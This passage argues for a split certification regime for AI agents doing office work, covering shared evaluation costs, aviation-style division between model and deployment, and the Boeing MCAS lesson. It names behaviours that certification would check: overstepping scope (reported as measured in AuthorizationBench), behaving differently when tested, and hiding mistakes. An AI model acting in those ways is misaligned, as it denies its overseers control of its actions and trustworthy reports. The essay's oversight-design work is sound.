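It is not feasible for the state to approve each deployment for office work. All the checks on the shop's refunds and payments cost about £1,420 a year, so an outside certificate at £5,000 a year would cost more than it saved, even if it replaced every check. But if 10,000 shops used the same model and split the cost of a £500,000 evaluation, each would pay £50.

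Certification could be divided, as it is in aviation, where an aircraft's design is certified separately from the airline that flies it. An outside evaluator would certify the model, covering whether it stays within scope, behaves differently when tested or hides its mistakes. The deploying organization would certify the agent for its particular job, covering its error rate on real cases, its permissions, the conditions it is approved for and the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. Where mistakes would mainly hurt people outside the organization, as in medicine, a professional body or regulator should also approve the deployment.

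A certificate for the model alone can't replace one for the model and the software around it. That software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has pointed out, according to EconoTimes. In AuthorizationBench, the same model overreached at noticeably different rates in different software. The evaluator should therefore test the model both by itself and in a few common products, and list those products on the model's certificate.

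Dividing the work this way also means that each certifier may assume the other has checked something that neither has. At Boeing, the people who knew how far MCAS could now move the tail were not the ones who judged whether that was safe. Each certificate should therefore list what it leaves to the other certifier, and one named person, here the shop's owner, should sign for the whole grant of autonomy. The developer should also have to warn customers before changing the model. Otherwise the owner would keep relying on certificates for an earlier version of the agent, and might learn of the change only when the monthly run of 300 saved refunds went wrong.
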